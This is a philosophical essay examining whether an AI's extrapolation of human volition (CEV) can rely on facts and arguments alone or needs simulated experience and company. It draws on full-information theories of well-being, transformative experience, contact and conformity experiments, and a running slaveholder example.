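Full-information accounts hold that what is good for a person is what they would want for their actual self if they were fully informed. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), the philosopher David Sobel gives the example of a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be miserable. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may likewise have no desire for it and still benefit from eating it. Both cases resemble Fred and his two boxes, except that the missing fact is what something would be like.

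Richard Brandt (1979), in *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, proposed what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person brings the relevant available facts to mind, vividly and repeatedly, at the moments when they matter, and Brandt counts a desire as rational if it survives this process. A man who has feared dogs since childhood, for example, would remind himself how seldom dogs bite every time he met one. Brandt excluded other people from the treatment because he didn't want their prestige, praise or punishments to affect the result. His procedure is in effect an extrapolation of one person's desires through reasoning alone.

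One difficulty is that full information can change people's wishes in ways that don't suit their less informed selves. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post, points out that someone who wants to see a film should look up the session times, but their fully informed self already knows the times and has no wish to look. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self's desire to do mathematics has little to do with what would be good for the labourer.

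Peter Railton's 1986 solution was to treat the informed self as an adviser. On this view, a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he considered his situation "from a standpoint fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances". This adviser must know much more than Brandt's patient, who needs only the facts available at the time. To rank the lives open to someone, the adviser must know what it would be like to live each one.

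Sobel explains why the theory needs this. If a woman wants a marriage but pictures it wrongly, then in a sense she wants only the marriage she pictures, not the actual one. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had asked for "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", and Sobel thinks the case for consulting informed desires is only as good as the forecast. The case for the generous reading of "knew more" depends on the forecast in the same way.

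### Reports, successive lives and forgetting

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel doubted that anyone could have such a forecast. He considered several ways of getting one and found problems with each.

The simplest way to learn about an experience without having it is to read or hear a report. According to a summary of the paper by the writer Gwern, *Against utilitarianism*, Sobel's objection is that some experiences contain information that people can get in no other way. People also interpret reports from their own point of view. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limits that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A slaveholder may read all of Equiano's book and still imagine how a slaveholder would feel in Equiano's place, which is mostly outraged at being enslaved by mistake. Some reports convey more than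 others, as the diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* showed, but even readers who were horrified by it did not learn what the voyage was like.

The next way is to live through all the possible lives one after another, but each life then changes how the later ones feel. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. Someone could have had many different first kisses, but after trying a few, they can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anyone. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, adds the example of President Kennedy's assassination, which would come as a shock only in the first of the lives in which it happens.

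Even a few experiences can happen in many different orders. Suppose ten experiences affect a man's view of slavery, including inheriting a plantation, going bankrupt, working beside a free black sailor and hearing Equiano speak. Any of the ten could come first, any of the remaining nine second, and so on, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. Twenty experiences would have about 2.4 quintillion.

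How many of these a designer needs to examine depends on how experiences affect each other:

| Assumption about each experience | Possible histories before it | For all ten experiences |
|---|---|---|
| It feels the same whatever came before | 1 | 10 |
| It matters which others came before, but not in what order | 512 | 5,120 |
| The order of the earlier ones matters too | 986,410 | 9,864,100 |

Disagreement between simulations is a bigger obstacle than their number, since a powerful machine could run a few million short ones. Sobel describes a careful test of ice cream flavours in which the tasters clean their palates and try the flavours in different orders, so that lingering toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. In that test, the effect of order is an error, and averaging over orders removes it. It is harder to call the effect of order an error when the experiences make up a life. A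 man who hears Equiano speak before he inherits a plantation may refuse the inheritance, while one who has owned it for ten years may hear only a threat to his income. Nobody could hear the speech uninfluenced by earlier experience, because a person with no history would have no views about property or cruelty to bring to it.

Averaging would still produce a number. If only 60% of the orders turned the man against slavery, though, his volition would be spread, and the machine would have less licence to act on it. (Whole societies can also end up in different places because of the order of events, which raises separate problems.)

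Sobel's last suggestion is that the person lives each life with no memory of the others, so that each first kiss feels like a first, and gets all the memories back at the end. Campbell compares this to a series of dreams that seem real while they last and that the dreamer recalls vividly on waking. But the person has to judge all the lives from one point of view, which may be very different from the one he had in any of them. For example, he may remember being devout, but as someone who has also lived forty lives as an atheist. Sobel adds that the process might drive him mad. A designer can't simply stipulate that he stays sane, since anyone who could go through this calmly may be too unlike the original person to speak for him.

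### Replies to the ordering problem

Campbell thinks forgetting can work if the judge compares lives two at a time and goes back to them as often as necessary. A life scores two points for every comparison it wins and one for every tie, and the totals give a ranking. Ten lives need only 45 comparisons. Campbell concedes that nobody can fully appreciate, at the same moment, a sadist's pleasure in causing pain and a philanthropist's pleasure in relieving it. He answers that people know whether they prefer chocolate or strawberry, even though they can't taste the two separately at the same moment either.

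This is a good answer to Campbell's question of how satisfying each life feels to the person living it. He expects different judges to agree because the satisfaction is already in the experience. But he also says the most satisfying life might be a serial killer's, and the judge might not want his actual self to live it. CEV has to find out what people would want, which comparing how satisfying lives feel may not show. For example, a slaveholder who compares his life with others may correctly report that owning slaves was very comfortable.

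*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* avoids forgetting by using several versions of the person, each of whom lives one life. Some of them then form a parliament, a model the post takes from Bostrom, where they vote and make trades. No member has to combine incompatible experiences, but none has lived enough of the lives to compare them all. If most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be insane. The members have to deal with one another, which restores some social interaction. However, they are all versions of the same person, so if that person is a slaveholder, the parliament includes only versions of him who have lived differently, and nobody who has been someone else.

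These replies work better for CEV than for the theories Sobel attacked, because CEV only has to produce a good estimate. Those theories define a person's good as what their informed self would want, so they need that self to be right in every case. *Against utilitarianism* likewise points out that Sobel's argument fails if the judge may sometimes be wrong. A few errors like the spoiled first kisses therefore don't matter much for CEV, but an error that pushes all the slaveholders in one direction would matter a great deal, and better averaging would not remove it.

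In a comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a commenter named Eliezer, evidently Yudkowsky, rejects the idea that one must live a life to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was wonderful. He wants the extrapolation procedure to know this without counting it as a reason to give him heroin. The procedure should ask how his current values judge a future experience, including how much he now cares about having his future desires fulfilled, rather than simply adopt the future desire at full strength. He admits that this moves Sobel's ordering problem elsewhere without solving it.

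The heroin example shows why a designer would want some distance between knowing about an experience and being moved by it, but in the slaveholder's case that distance does harm. If he judges the experience of being enslaved by his current values, he may understand perfectly how terrible it is for the enslaved person and still give it as little weight as before. Brown's West African princes had even been enslaved themselves. To treat the addict and the slaveholder differently, the procedure must be able to tell a corrupting experience from an instructive one, and more information about what the two are like will not make that possible.

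### Whose judgement it is

Connie Rosati (1995) raises a related doubt about whether the adviser is still the person whose good is in question, since full information is supposed to replace a person's limited outlook with an "unlimited bird's-eye perspective". Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, illustrates the problem with the example of a man who freely tells his friends what is wrong with them. To know how much this hurts them, his adviser has to empathise with them. But if the man lacks empathy, he may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for him, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would.

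On the generous reading of "knew more", the slaveholder has to learn what bondage is like from the inside. He can't do that without the capacity to feel what the enslaved feel, so if he lacks that capacity, the procedure has to give it to him. This changes his character under a clause that was only supposed to correct his beliefs. Yudkowsky's third clause allows changes of character, but only in directions that the person wishes for. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) similarly replies to Rosati that people's ideals for themselves are part of what motivates them, so a callous man who wishes he were kinder has reason to listen to a kinder adviser. The reply doesn't apply to a man who is content to be callous.

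Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could choose at all. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of "resolute obtuseness" means choosing which tastes to have. An adviser who fully appreciated both lives would have to adapt so completely to each that it would have no standpoint from which to prefer either. Norlin objects that she hasn't shown such a being to be impossible, only very hard to imagine. He suggests that an account based on everything a person is *capable* of knowing might escape her arguments. That account would suit CEV poorly, because a slaveholder may be incapable of knowing the very thing that would change his mind.

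Shemmer suggests a test that favours reasoning-only extrapolation. He imagines an informed self who converts to a religion that the evidence allows but doesn't require. That self would like the actual self to convert too, but the actual self has no good reason to. Shemmer concludes that the informed self should recommend only what it could in principle justify to the actual self, or at least to someone the actual self has good reason to trust. Otherwise the advice becomes "an imposition". Suppose a slaveholder spends years among free black people and comes to oppose slavery. Shemmer's test rejects the change if he can't explain it, and if he can, a designer could give the explanation to his earlier self directly.

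The test allows experience a larger role than this suggests, because the slaveholder doesn't have to follow the justification himself. Someone he trusts could follow it instead, and that person may have needed the years of company to understand it.

### Whether a procedure can install the knowledge

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes experiences that teach a person something he could not have learned beforehand and also change what he wants. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, does only the first. Becoming a parent usually does both, so Paul argues that people can't choose it in the ordinary way, by imagining the outcomes and picking the one they prefer.

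A machine that could read minds could reduce a person's ignorance of how having a child would feel, by finding thousands of parents who resembled him before they had children and predicting his reaction from theirs. It would still have to deal with the change in what he wants. He may be glad to have had a child if he has one, and equally glad to have stayed childless if he hasn't. Even if both predictions are accurate, they don't settle which version of him is the one whose preferences the procedure should follow. Growing up among different people raises the same difficulty, since each upbringing may produce an adult who approves of it.

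David Lewis goes further on the ignorance itself than any of the replies to Sobel. He was answering Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Lewis (1990), in *What Experience Teaches*, argues that she gains the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine red, not a new fact. Having the experience is the only practical way to get these abilities, but Lewis thought that very precise neurosurgery might in principle make the same change in her brain.

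If Lewis is right, a procedure that edits a model of someone's mind could do what his surgeon does, and give the slaveholder the ability to imagine bondage without putting him through it. This would also avoid most of the ordering problem, because people can have many abilities at once, and learning to swim doesn't make someone worse at French. The procedure could install at once the abilities to imagine a hundred different first kisses, with nothing to forget afterwards. Such abilities would be enough for Lewis's own theory of value, which, as Sobel notes, requires a completely accurate imagination rather than knowledge of every fact.

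The slaveholder may prefer not to use the ability, but Brandt's treatment could make him use it repeatedly, whenever he thought about his property. Working out what to install is harder. The look of red depends on fairly simple facts about eyes and brains, but the effect of thirty years of bondage on this particular man depends on the overseer, on the friends who hid him and on the day someone sold his daughter. To calculate that effect, the machine may have to model those people and those years, in which case it would not have avoided social extrapolation.

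The machine could save much of that work by using the memories of people who have lived such lives. In 1780 the minds available to it would have included those of hundreds of thousands of enslaved people. Their memories would show what bondage was like for them, and the machine would have to estimate only what it would have been like for the slaveholder. This seems to be the best argument for letting information replace experience, but it covers only lives that people have already led. Nobody in 1780 could remember growing up in a Britain that had long since abolished slavery and treated black citizens as equals. If moral growth depends on experiences of that kind, the machine could not get them from anyone's memories.

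### What other people supply

Much of what people learn with others isn't especially social. For example, a person can go hungry alone, and a memory of hunger could be installed just as a memory of seeing red could. But three things seem to require someone else: being answered back, depending on another person, and being recognised or refused.

A list of every good objection to the slaveholder's views could not replace an opponent who answers back, even though this looks like the easiest part of the experience to replace. A good opponent responds to what the slaveholder has just said, including an excuse he thought of a moment ago. If he could make any of three remarks at each of ten turns, a script would need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 branches, and real speech would require far more. A system that produces suitable replies without a script has to keep track of what he says, detect what he avoids and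 work out what Equiano would say next, so it is already a model of at least Equiano's side of the argument. The model could be fairly crude if the aim were only to expose bad reasoning.

One mind can know part of what dependence involves, such as how it feels to be too ill to stand and to hear someone coming with water. But the sick man also learns that someone else controlled whether he got help, and that this person could have stayed away but came anyway. A procedure can give him the memory, but if no such person existed and nobody would have come, he learns something false from it. To make what he learns true, the procedure has to predict what the other person would have done, so it again needs a model of them.

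Recognition and refusal raise this problem more sharply. Suppose the procedure shows the slaveholder a man he once owned, who refuses to shake his hand. The refusal can shame him only if he takes it to be that man's own answer. If the procedure merely designed the figure to produce shame and he knows this, the refusal means little. If he doesn't know, the procedure is deceiving him while claiming to show what he would want if he "knew more". In Arbital's version, people know everything that the AI knows, so he would always find out. The refusal can still shame him if it is an accurate prediction of how the real man would respond.

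One informed mind can therefore have much of this if the procedure accurately predicts how other people would respond, which requires modelling them. The modelling could still be one-sided. A machine could work out how the freed man would answer today and change only the slaveholder. That would take much less computation than simulating a shared life, and it may be enough to correct one man's false picture of another.

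Information about what the slaveholder and the freed man think now leaves out how both might change. After the refusal, the slaveholder might apologise, the freed man might decide what he would accept, and the two might settle on terms that a survey of their present minds would not reveal because neither has thought of them yet. Tam's idea of national honour is similar, since what it meant to be British depended on how Britons responded to one another. The premise that information can replace a life among other people fails here because there is no fact yet for the procedure to supply. A designer could model the conversation to find out what they would agree on, but that would be simulating shared social experience, as the social clause requires.

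### Experiments on real and imagined contact

Psychologists and economists have tested much smaller versions of this question. They compared people who met members of another group with people who didn't, or who only imagined meeting them, and mostly measured prejudice.

Imagined contact is the easiest substitute for real contact. In one experiment, Husnu and Crisp (2010) had British students spend a few minutes imagining either a pleasant meeting with a Muslim stranger or an outdoor scene. Those who imagined the meeting said they were more willing to meet Muslims in future, a large effect of 0.86 standard deviations. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment as one of thirteen in the Many Labs project, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, which had 36 samples and 6,344 participants in all. They found an effect of about 0.13. The effect was probably real, but it was a small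 change in what people said they would do, measured minutes after the exercise.

In *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) found 27 experiments on real contact that assigned people at random and measured the outcome at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, but the effect was considerably weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice, and none of the studies tested that kind of prejudice in adults over 25. The studies behind the 0.13 and 0.39 figures involved different people, groups and measures, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the value of really meeting someone.

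Two trials in sports leagues are more informative because they controlled who met whom. In *Building Social Cohesion between Christians and Muslims through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Salma Mousa studied 51 amateur football teams of Christians displaced by the Islamic State. She randomly assigned each team to receive either Muslim players or extra Christian players. After two months, Christians with Muslim teammates were about 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship award, and about 13 points more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season. They were also more likely to be training with Muslims six months later. But they were hardly more willing to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, and their stated attitudes to Muslims did not change consistently.

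Matt Lowe (2021), in *Types of Contact*, recruited 1,261 young men from different castes in rural India and assigned 800 of them to play in cricket leagues. He randomized the castes of each player's teammates and opponents. Having teammates from other castes led to more friendships across caste and less favouritism towards the player's own caste. Having opponents from other castes generally led to fewer such friendships. All the players could see who was on the field and how well they played, so the difference probably came from whether they needed each other to win. This is some evidence that depending on other people has effects beyond those of observing them.

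*Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (Scacco and Warren, 2018) describes a trial in Nigeria that taught computer skills for sixteen weeks to young Christian and Muslim men from parts of Kaduna that had seen riots. Men in mixed classes ended up no less prejudiced than men in classes of their own religion, but they discriminated less when sharing out money in a game. The researchers traced much of this gap to the unmixed classes, where spending time with their own group led men to discriminate more than those who had taken no course.

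*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) is the closest test of whether arguments alone work as well as a personal exchange. It reports three experiments in which canvassers talked to 6,869 voters in the United States. In the first, on unauthorized immigrants, conversations that contained only arguments had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging them, attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations, and the improvement lasted at least four months. The effect is tiny, but the two kinds of conversation were otherwise the same. In later work on which part of the exchange mattered, Kalla and Broockman mainly credited hearing about another person's experience. If they are right, a well-chosen account of someone's experience may have much of the same effect as the conversation.

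The people in these studies did not resemble the minds that CEV would consult. The students in the imagined-contact studies had a few minutes and an ordinary imagination, so they would have pictured whatever Muslim stranger they already expected to meet. An idealized person with an accurate imagination might get far more from the exercise, so the poor result in Many Labs is evidence about the imaginations people have now. If Mousa's players warmed to their teammates because they learned that these particular men were friendly and reliable, then an idealization in which they "knew more" could have given them that information before the first match. A sportsmanship vote is also not a considered view about what Christians and Muslims owe each other.

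The experiments are more useful against a simple version of reasoning-only extrapolation, one that gives a model of an ordinary person some facts and arguments and asks what they now want. Kalla and Broockman's voters heard the arguments and did not change their views. A designer who expects better from idealized minds has to say whether the difference comes from more time to think, a more accurate imagination or a new capacity for sympathy. A new capacity for sympathy would be a change in the person's character, which the clause on knowledge does not authorize.

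## Telling moral learning from conditioning

Living with other people can make someone kinder or more callous. A procedure that simulates social life will produce both kinds of change, so its designer needs a rule for deciding which changes count towards what a person "would want". A change of moral view is moral learning if it responds to something that bears on whether the view is right, and conditioning if pressure, habit or interest would have produced it whatever the view's merits. These definitions are hard to apply even to a familiar case.

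The blogger Scott Alexander describes such a case in *Don't Be An Asch-Hole* (2014). A Southerner of the early 1800s, say a slaveholder, has grown up in a society built on slavery, where nearly everyone he knows approves of it. He has read that the Romans and Israelites kept slaves, and he has heard plausible arguments for slavery. Someone brings him to the present, tells him that practically everybody now thinks slavery is wrong, and lets him live here for a few years. Alexander can't imagine the man staying pro-slavery for long.

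Alexander is puzzled that the man would have learned so few facts. He would meet capable and intelligent black people, but Southerners already knew that Frederick Douglass was intelligent, and it changed nobody's mind. The man may merely have conformed. If so, he might conform again once he got home. Or his years here may have turned his thoughts towards the truth and let him notice valid arguments he had missed, in which case he would go home a little wiser than his countrymen.

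Alexander probably understates what the man would learn. By living in the United States today for a few years, he would learn that his country could free every slave and become far richer, and that the freed people did not take the mass revenge that Condorcet feared. But a reasoning-only procedure could give him these facts without moving him there. It is harder to tell whether any further change in his views would be moral learning or conditioning.

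In the reverse case, a person of today who has always thought slavery monstrous goes to live among slaveholders. They are affectionate parents and generous hosts, and they find his objections childish. After a few years he dines with them without thinking about who cooked the meal, and after ten he owns slaves himself. He too has learned few new facts. If surroundings can win over the slaveholder so easily, they probably have some power over the visitor too. Most Quakers in Barbados came to terms with slavery while Quakers in Pennsylvania turned against it, which suggests that surroundings do have this power.

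Alexander also wonders whether an intelligent Southerner could stay at home and get the same benefit by imagining a world where everyone was certain that slavery was terrible. He tries the exercise on himself. He thinks he would still argue for abortion if he were told that nobody in the real world accepts it, but would have little to say in his defence if he were told that everyone else had become a vegan. A commenter who tried the abortion version stopped being pro-choice. The exercise may show which views a person can defend when holding them is shameful, but some people are better at defending their views than others, and a view can be right even if it is hard to defend.

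### How much pressure alone can do

People will agree with a group even when nobody gives them a reason to. In the experiments that Asch (1955) described in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seven to nine male students sat in a room and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one were secretly following the experimenter's instructions to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. People erred less than 1% of the time without group pressure, but the 123 students Asch tested under it accepted the wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices. Some gave in even when the lines differed by seven inches.

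The same figures show a good deal of independence. About a quarter of the students never gave in. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, which criticises one-sided retellings of famous psychology experiments, points out that roughly 68% of the answers on the critical trials were independent. When one other person answered correctly, the students made only a quarter as many errors. Even a dissenter whose answer was more wrong than the majority's brought the error rate down to 9%.

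Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with five confederates in each group. They analysed the answers of 202 of the 210 people they recruited. When the group gave a wrong answer, participants did too 33% of the time, or 25% of the time if they earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. An earlier review of 44 close replications had found an average of 25% without payment. Intelligence, measured by a six-item puzzle test, had no significant relation to conformity in the sample as a whole. The test was short, but the result doesn't support the hope that having "thought faster" would protect people from group pressure.

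The Bern researchers then asked five political questions, to which the confederates unanimously answered yes in some groups and no in others. The participants' answers followed:

| Should this group have more power or freedom? | Said yes when the group said yes | Said yes when the group said no |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government (power) | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions (power) | 72% | 29% |
| Employers' association (power) | 44% | 6% |
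| Citizens (liberties) | 81% | 33% |
| Companies (freedom) | 46% | 8% |

Every group applied pressure in one direction or the other, so the average gap of 38 percentage points combines the effects of two opposite pressures. We can't tell from it how far either one moved people from what they would have said alone. The participants were also students among strangers, answering moderate questions that many had perhaps never considered. As Franzen and Mader acknowledge, people may be much firmer about opinions that are part of their identity, as a slaveholder's views on slavery surely are.

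However, the slaveholder faces years of pressure, not half an hour, from people he increasingly wants to belong with. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a Bosnian replication in which students conformed more to a majority from their own group than to a majority from another group. His hosts' disapproval might therefore affect him more once he had made friends among them.

None of this proves he would only be pretending. Some of Asch's students knew better and went along anyway, but others quickly concluded, "I am wrong, they are right." That can be a reasonable conclusion. If six people with good eyesight disagree with you about a line, you have some reason to doubt your eyes. The slaveholder likewise has some reason to doubt his conscience if a whole civilisation condemns slavery. These reasons are stronger if the other people judged for themselves. Asch similarly thinks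 that consensus in a society is productive only if each person contributes independently. Most people today grew up among others who already condemned slavery, so their number is weaker evidence than it looks.

Conversation makes the two influences even harder to separate. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (2018), Mallinson and Hatemi gave some participants written information that contradicted their opinion on a local political issue, and 8% changed their minds. Others discussed the issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, and 38% changed theirs. The study had only 58 participants, so the exact figures are unreliable. A discussion contains arguments, questions and examples as well as pressure, so even a reliable difference would not show which of these changed people's minds.

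### Four tests

A designer might hope to sort the changes by asking the person about them. Would he endorse the change beforehand? Does he endorse it afterwards? Does it survive his learning what caused it? Does it last when he goes home? Both travellers can sit all four tests:

| Test | Slaveholder in a free society | Person of today in a slaveholding society | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
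| Endorses it beforehand | No | No | Rejects growth along with corruption |
| Endorses it afterwards | Yes | Yes, if he has really changed | Approves successful indoctrination |
| Survives learning the cause | Probably, if he has found reasons of his own | Doubtful, though a taste for being served may survive | Keeps altered tastes, discards sound views with embarrassing origins |
| Lasts at home | Unclear | Probably not | Favours whatever people at home believe |

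Asking beforehand protects a person today from being conditioned by his hosts, but it would equally protect a slaveholder from hosts who could teach him that slavery is wrong. Yudkowsky raises this problem when he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would be horrified that slavery had ended, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. Arbital has a similar example, in which ancient Greeks build CEV, look at the result before running it, and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle.

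The person could instead approve the process without seeing where it leads, but such approval means little if they expect it to confirm what they already believe. In Yudkowsky's paper, imaginary al-Qaeda programmers are happy for him to extrapolate humanity quite far because they expect everyone to end up accepting Islam. A slaveholder who is sure that any honest inquiry will vindicate slavery may consent to a few years abroad for the same reason. If those years turn him against slavery, he consented on a mistaken prediction, and it's debatable whether his consent gives anyone permission to act on his new views.

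Endorsement afterwards has the opposite fault, since a person whose standards have changed judges the change by the new ones. The slaveholder and the man who now owns the cook both thank their hosts for opening their eyes. Alexander once dreamed that God told him Christianity had been right about everything, and it seemed obvious in retrospect. When he woke up, it seemed equally obvious that it had only been a dream. He felt both times that he had finally seen the truth, so a designer can't use that feeling to tell which change of mind was learning.

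Telling the person what changed him is more promising, because much conditioning depends on his not noticing it. All of Asch's students who gave in underestimated how often they had done so, and nearly all the participants said they preferred independence to conformity. A procedure that showed them an accurate count would give them self-knowledge they would probably want to act on. But many of those who gave in already suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker or were fooled by an optical illusion, and they still went along when they had to answer. Knowing about a pressure may therefore not remove it while the group is still present.

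Disclosure also fails when conditioning has changed what a person cares about. The visitor to the slaveholders may understand that luxury has made him selfish and no longer mind. A strict version of the test, which rejects any view that began in conformity, would leave very few moral views and would threaten his original hatred of slavery too. He probably acquired that hatred as a child from people who all shared it, long before he could have defended it.

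Alexander considers sending the travellers home because it removes the group's influence, but it also puts each man under pressure to return to his old opinion. If the slaveholder still opposes slavery after five years back among slaveholders, that is impressive. If the visitor drops his new tolerance of slavery after a week back in the present, his old friends' disgust would explain it just as well as a recovered conscience. The test therefore makes it hard for a good change to survive in a bad society. Persistence isn't conclusive either, since an earlier experiment cited by Mallinson and Hatemi found that changes in political attitude lasted after contact with a unanimously opposed group had ended, even though there had been no discussion.

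In a simulation, the designer could improve on the return home by moving both men to a place where nobody cares what they think about slavery, telling them everything about how they changed, and giving them time. Since the machine reads their wishes directly, it could also distinguish a man who had gone back to his old view from one who had only learned to keep quiet. This would detect most changes that depend on continuing pressure or on ignorance of it, but not an altered taste or a lost sympathy, which can survive solitude and full information.

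### Valid directions of change

Yudkowsky instead specifies which kinds of cause make a change count as moral progress, so the procedure does not depend on the changed person's opinion of the change. On Arbital, he writes that every improvement is a change, "but not every change is an improvement", and that letting a superintelligence change at random would not capture moral progress. The designer also cannot define progress as movement towards, say, liberal democratic values, because that would assume the answer the procedure is supposed to find.

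Predicting what people will think in a thousand years doesn't help, because the AI's own actions would affect their views. And if it did nothing, people might by then have accidentally "blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their own brains. The forecast could be accurate and still give no one today a reason to defer to it. Likewise, predicting what the slaveholder would believe after ten years in a given town doesn't establish whether he should believe it.

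Yudkowsky wants a criterion abstract enough that the ancient Greeks could have written it. His examples are moral changes that come with new facts, more arguments or better self-knowledge, which are the three directions on Arbital's list. A Greek could accept all three without knowing that they might lead him to stop valuing glorious deaths.

The criterion handles the man who came to own the cook well. Habit and comfort changed him. He could have met most of the same facts and arguments at home, and a clear view of his own motives would count against the change. If his hosts persuaded him with claims about what black people are like, more knowledge would undo that. In the slaveholder's case, the criterion keeps only the part of the change that facts, arguments and self-knowledge would have produced without the company he kept.

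Arbital introduces these directions with "such as" and "for example", so the list may be incomplete, and a designer could try to add a social direction. The 2004 wording would be a poor choice, though, because a designer who selects influences for their "niceness" has already assumed that people ought to become nice.

The existing list has a gap of its own, because some arguments work by conditioning. A skilled speaker can wear a listener down, flatter him, or repeat a bad argument until it sounds familiar. The companion page on *normative extrapolated volition* limits which additional arguments count. Some such limit is clearly necessary, but it means that a designer who avoids all simulated company still has to distinguish learning from conditioning.

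### Progress and the random walk

The strongest reason for such a criterion is that we can't get one by looking back at history. In his 2008 blog post *Whither Moral Progress?*, Yudkowsky recalls a dialogue in which one character, Obert, cites the end of slavery and other changes as proof of moral progress. The other, Subhan, replies that if you measure progress only by how close people have come to your present views, a random walk will look like progress too.

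An invented example shows how convincing the illusion can be. Suppose a society has answers to 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and each century every answer has a 10% chance of flipping for no reason at all. Judged by today's answers, the society would on average have got this many right:

| Years ago | Answers that match today's |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 |
| 500 | 66 |
| 200 | 82 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 0 | 100 |

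Judged by today's values, the last thousand years look like accelerating moral progress. People in any other century would also see history as progress towards their own values, and if people today could see the future, they would see moral decline at the same rate. A simulated community that lived together for fifty years and then reviewed its own development would be just as likely to conclude that it had improved.

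Yudkowsky considers the reply that people don't usually think they have reached the end of moral progress. He can easily imagine a future civilisation that counts chimpanzees as people and condemns ours for its treatment of them. He concedes that this doesn't settle the matter, since he might be mistaken about what kind of process produced the earlier changes. To answer Subhan, he says, one has to show that moral change has a direction and explain how people acquire a moral ideal they previously lacked.

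One commenter proposed counting reversals, which is a sensible test for randomness that a designer could apply to a simulation. In the invented society, about 26 of the 100 answers would have flipped at least twice within a thousand years, whereas steady movement in one direction would produce hardly any double flips. But moral opinion can move steadily without improving. Another commenter suggested that technology had pushed it one way so far and might later push it another, so that slavery could return if someone invented perfect mind control. A propaganda ministry would also produce few reversals. Showing that the changes came from facts, arguments and self-knowledge would rule out these causes as well as randomness, whereas counting reversals tests only for randomness.

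### Good changes with bad causes

One objection to Yudkowsky's criterion is that it would exclude some of the clearest moral gains in history. If Tam is right, many Britons turned against the slave trade because opposing it had become part of being a good Briton, and others probably followed their neighbours. These people may not have learned a new fact or weighed a new argument. A criterion that disqualifies their change of heart seems flawed.

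A defender can reply that what causes someone to hold a view is separate from what justifies it. Children learn by drill that seven times eight is 56, often under threat of a bad mark, but that doesn't put the answer in doubt. Likewise, what slavery did to people justifies abolition, however a particular Briton came to support it. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this. He asks what change would predictably occur if people considered more arguments, and those arguments could lead people to a view that somebody in fact picked up from his neighbours, so extrapolation could keep the moral gain without the historical accident that produced it.

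This reply works for any Briton whom the reasons would have persuaded. It works much less well for one who understands everything about the trade and still puts national greatness first. A pupil who doubts the multiplication can count out seven rows of eight, but this man has no comparable way to check his priorities. The claim that the reasons justify abolition whether or not they move him is a moral judgement, almost certainly a correct one. But if the designer builds that judgement into the procedure, he installs his own principles, which CEV was meant to avoid.

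So the criterion will tend to exclude most bad changes but miss some good ones. This may suit Yudkowsky's aim that the machine be conservative about approving actions, but he also wants it to be sensitive to objections and to stop when people's future selves would be horrified. If people could come to feel that horror only through life among others, a procedure that ignores such life would miss their objection. Some practice as bad as slavery could then continue with only its victims protesting in the extrapolation.

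### Wisdom and company

If facts and arguments leave out too much, the designer might let a wiser version of the person decide which social influences count. That runs into the circularity in defining wisdom. Yudkowsky avoids this by starting with a self who only knows more and thinks faster, then letting each improved self define the next step. He writes that the extrapolation has to climb from "the foothills of your current self", and that the finished volition can't direct the steps that lead to it.

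For social influences, this method would go roughly as follows:

1. Give the slaveholder more facts, arguments and self-knowledge.
2. Ask this improved self whose company, if anyone's, should influence him.
3. Simulate that company, then ask the man he becomes to choose again.
4. Stop when the choices no longer change.

This avoids circularity in the definition, because each step uses only a notion of good influence that an earlier step has supplied. But it may not protect against bad company. A man who joins a sect will choose fellow believers in every later round, so his choices will settle quickly. So will those of a slaveholder who prefers the company of other slaveholders. A steady state shows only that the procedure has finished, and a closed community reaches one sooner than an open community does.

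Yudkowsky admits that different starting definitions may lead to different self-consistent end points, each the best by its own standard. This doesn't trouble him much as long as the result is a nice place to live, and he suggests that CEV might survey the possible starting points to see whether one stands out. Agreement across separate runs would be some indirect evidence for a choice of company, but nobody can check that choice as directly as Fred can look in a box. The outcome of the iteration therefore depends heavily on its starting definition.

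Those terms could describe pressure rather than wisdom or niceness, because a designer can recognise pressure without knowing who is right about slavery. Asch's results suggest a rule that nobody should have to face a unanimous group alone, since a single dissenter greatly weakened the majority's influence even when he was wrong himself. Another rule might be that nobody is penalised for disagreeing. Both rules would bind abolitionists and slaveholders equally, and either side could accept them in advance.

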